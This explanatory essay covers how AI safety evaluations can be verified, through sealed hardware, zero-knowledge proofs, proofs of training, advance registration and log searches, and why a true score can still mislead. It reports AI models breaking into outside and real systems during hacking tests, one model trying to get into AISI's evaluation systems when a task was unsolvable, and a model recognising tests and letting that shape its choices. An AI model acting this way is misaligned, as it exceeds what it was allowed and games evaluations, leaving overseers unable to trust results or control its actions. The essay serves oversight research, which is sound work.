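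Independent testing was still patchy in 2026. In the latest Transparency Index, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let outsiders test their models before release. Few organisations can run the most dangerous tests, so a disruption at one matters. AISI reported in August that its AI agents had taken action against real people during a hacking test. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want assurance about safety tests before they allow a model's release, which would increase demand for evaluators.

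### Tests inside secure hardware

An audit usually requires the company to trust the auditor with its weights, and the auditor to trust the company with its questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, replace much of this trust with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The process has four steps:

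1. The hardware signs a hash of the software running in the sealed area, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The company and the auditor check the signature.
2. The company uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads encrypted questions and grading code. Neither can see what the other has sent.
3. The hardware runs the test and signs an attestation that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. The attestation goes into a public log.
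4. When a customer later uses the model in the same kind of hardware, each answer comes with an attestation that the tested model produced it.

For the card in the example, this would prove that the model scored 62% on that test and that the customer was using the same model.

The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. The sealed area made the test about 2.2 times as expensive as on similar processors without one. The sealed version cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues give a figure of 21.7 times, but their price table shows that this compares the GPU with unsealed processors. The sealed version was also about 110 times slower than the GPU, so 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take 15 hours instead of 8 minutes. That is tolerable for an occasional test but not for a busy service. The researchers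 expect GPUs with built-in sealed areas to bring the extra cost down to as little as five times, although at the time of the paper this hardware couldn't spread one model over several GPUs, as the largest models require.

The model also had to be quantised to fit into memory. The quantised version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the full version, run on a GPU, scored 58.9%. The hardware can attest that the quantised version came from the full one, but the lower score still isn't correct for the full model.

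Everyone must also trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found several attacks on sealed areas of this kind. Repeating the test on hardware from different makers gives more confidence in the result, but it also makes a leak more likely, since one compromised chip could expose the weights.

Laminator, a 2024 design by Vasisht Duddu and colleagues, applies the same idea to individual entries in a model card, so a reader could verify the stated accuracy separately from the statement about training data.

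### Proofs without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the test and produces a mathematical proof that those weights gave the stated answers. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs require a lot of computation because the company must prove every multiplication in the model's calculation. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system, zkML, as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. For the largest models, these proofs are therefore practical only for very short tests.

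Proofs of training are harder still, because a training run is much longer than a test. In one method that takes less computation, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. An auditor picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training for each, and checks that the resulting weights are close to the saved ones. They are unlikely to match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently.

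Suppose the training run of the 73-billion-parameter model has 1,000 intervals and the auditor repeats 30. That takes 3% of the original computing power, or about 5,700 hardware days. If the company gave false data for a tenth of the intervals, the auditor has a 96% chance of finding at least one false interval. If it hid a single interval of training on pirated books, the auditor has a 3% chance of finding it. The auditor would also miss any experiment that never became part of the final model.

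### Why a true score can still mislead

An attested score of 62% could be correct and still overstate the model's ability. If 50 of the 500 test questions were in the training data and the model had memorised their answers, it would have got 260 of the other 450 right, or 58%. The Transparency Index found that no company adequately disclosed this overlap. Retesting the model on 500 new questions wouldn't reliably detect a gap of 4 points.

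Weak elicitation makes a model seem less capable than it is, and rerunning the test with the same settings would only reproduce the low score. Appendix 3.2 of the Code therefore requires signatories to elicit the model's capabilities as skilfully as the people who might misuse it could, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it more computing time. Evaluators can check this only if the report describes what the signatory tried.

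A model can also cheat on a test. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report describes a hacking test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI treats its count of cheating attempts as a minimum because its monitor may miss some. Any undetected success would make a score too high.

The most serious limit on safety tests is that models recognise them. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release AISI test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The model may not have believed this or acted on it, but Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports signs that recognising the test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts, up from 36%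 for Opus 5.5.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed. The direction isn't obvious. A model that suspects a test may behave unusually well, which would make the results too reassuring. It may also take more risks because it thinks nobody can get hurt. When Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, they had been told that they were in a simulation.

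Looking only at runs where the model shows no sign of recognising the test doesn't solve the problem, because there may be very few. If a model shows signs of recognition in 190 of 200 runs and behaves well in the other ten, its true rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't recognise a test could still be as high as 26%. Some recognition may also leave no visible sign. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs don't help, because they prove only what the model did in the test.

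### Whether anyone can prove that a record is complete

A company can prove that it ran a test by producing the result, but to prove that it ran no others, it would have to account for everything its computers did with the model. Attested hardware could in principle record every test run on it, but the company could copy the weights to another machine and test them there.

The Code's security rules help to close that gap by requiring signatories to keep an internal register of every device and location that stores a copy of an unreleased model's weights. If each machine on the register also kept a signed log of its work, an auditor could establish that the list of tests was complete for those machines. The auditor would still miss any copy left off the register, and any tests of earlier versions that the company had deleted.

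Advance registration would make selective reporting harder without such elaborate equipment. Medical researchers already register drug trials before they enrol patients. An AI company could similarly give the AI Office a list of planned tests, the number of runs, the score that would count as worrying and a hash of the questions. It would then have to report every result or explain why a test didn't take place. The company in the earlier example would have had to register all ten sets of questions and couldn't have published only the best result.

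A dishonest company could still run the tests in secret, see which went well and register only those. Registration should therefore happen before training ends, when nobody can yet know the final model's scores. The company would need some freedom to add tests later, because new dangers come to light, but the registration dates would show which ones it had added.

The Code already contains a weak form of registration, because signatories must state in their safety frameworks when they will run their lighter tests. The Office could compare that schedule with the results it receives and ask about any that are missing.

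Searching logs can uncover tests and incidents that nobody planned to report, but a company searching its own logs may miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and that review found no further cases as serious as the first four.

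The prospect of an outside review exposed a gap in Anthropic's own search. An auditor's random checks might not have found it. If an incident takes up 100 of 481 million transcripts, a random sample of one million has only a 19% chance of including any of them. An auditor needs to know where to look and has to trust that the company handed over all its logs.

Whistleblowers may know of a bad test result that was left out of the report or a server that isn't on the register. A tip such as "ask for the second biology test from March" would let the AI Office request one file instead of searching millions. But whistleblowers can report only what someone noticed, and people may never notice a test that software ran overnight and then deleted.
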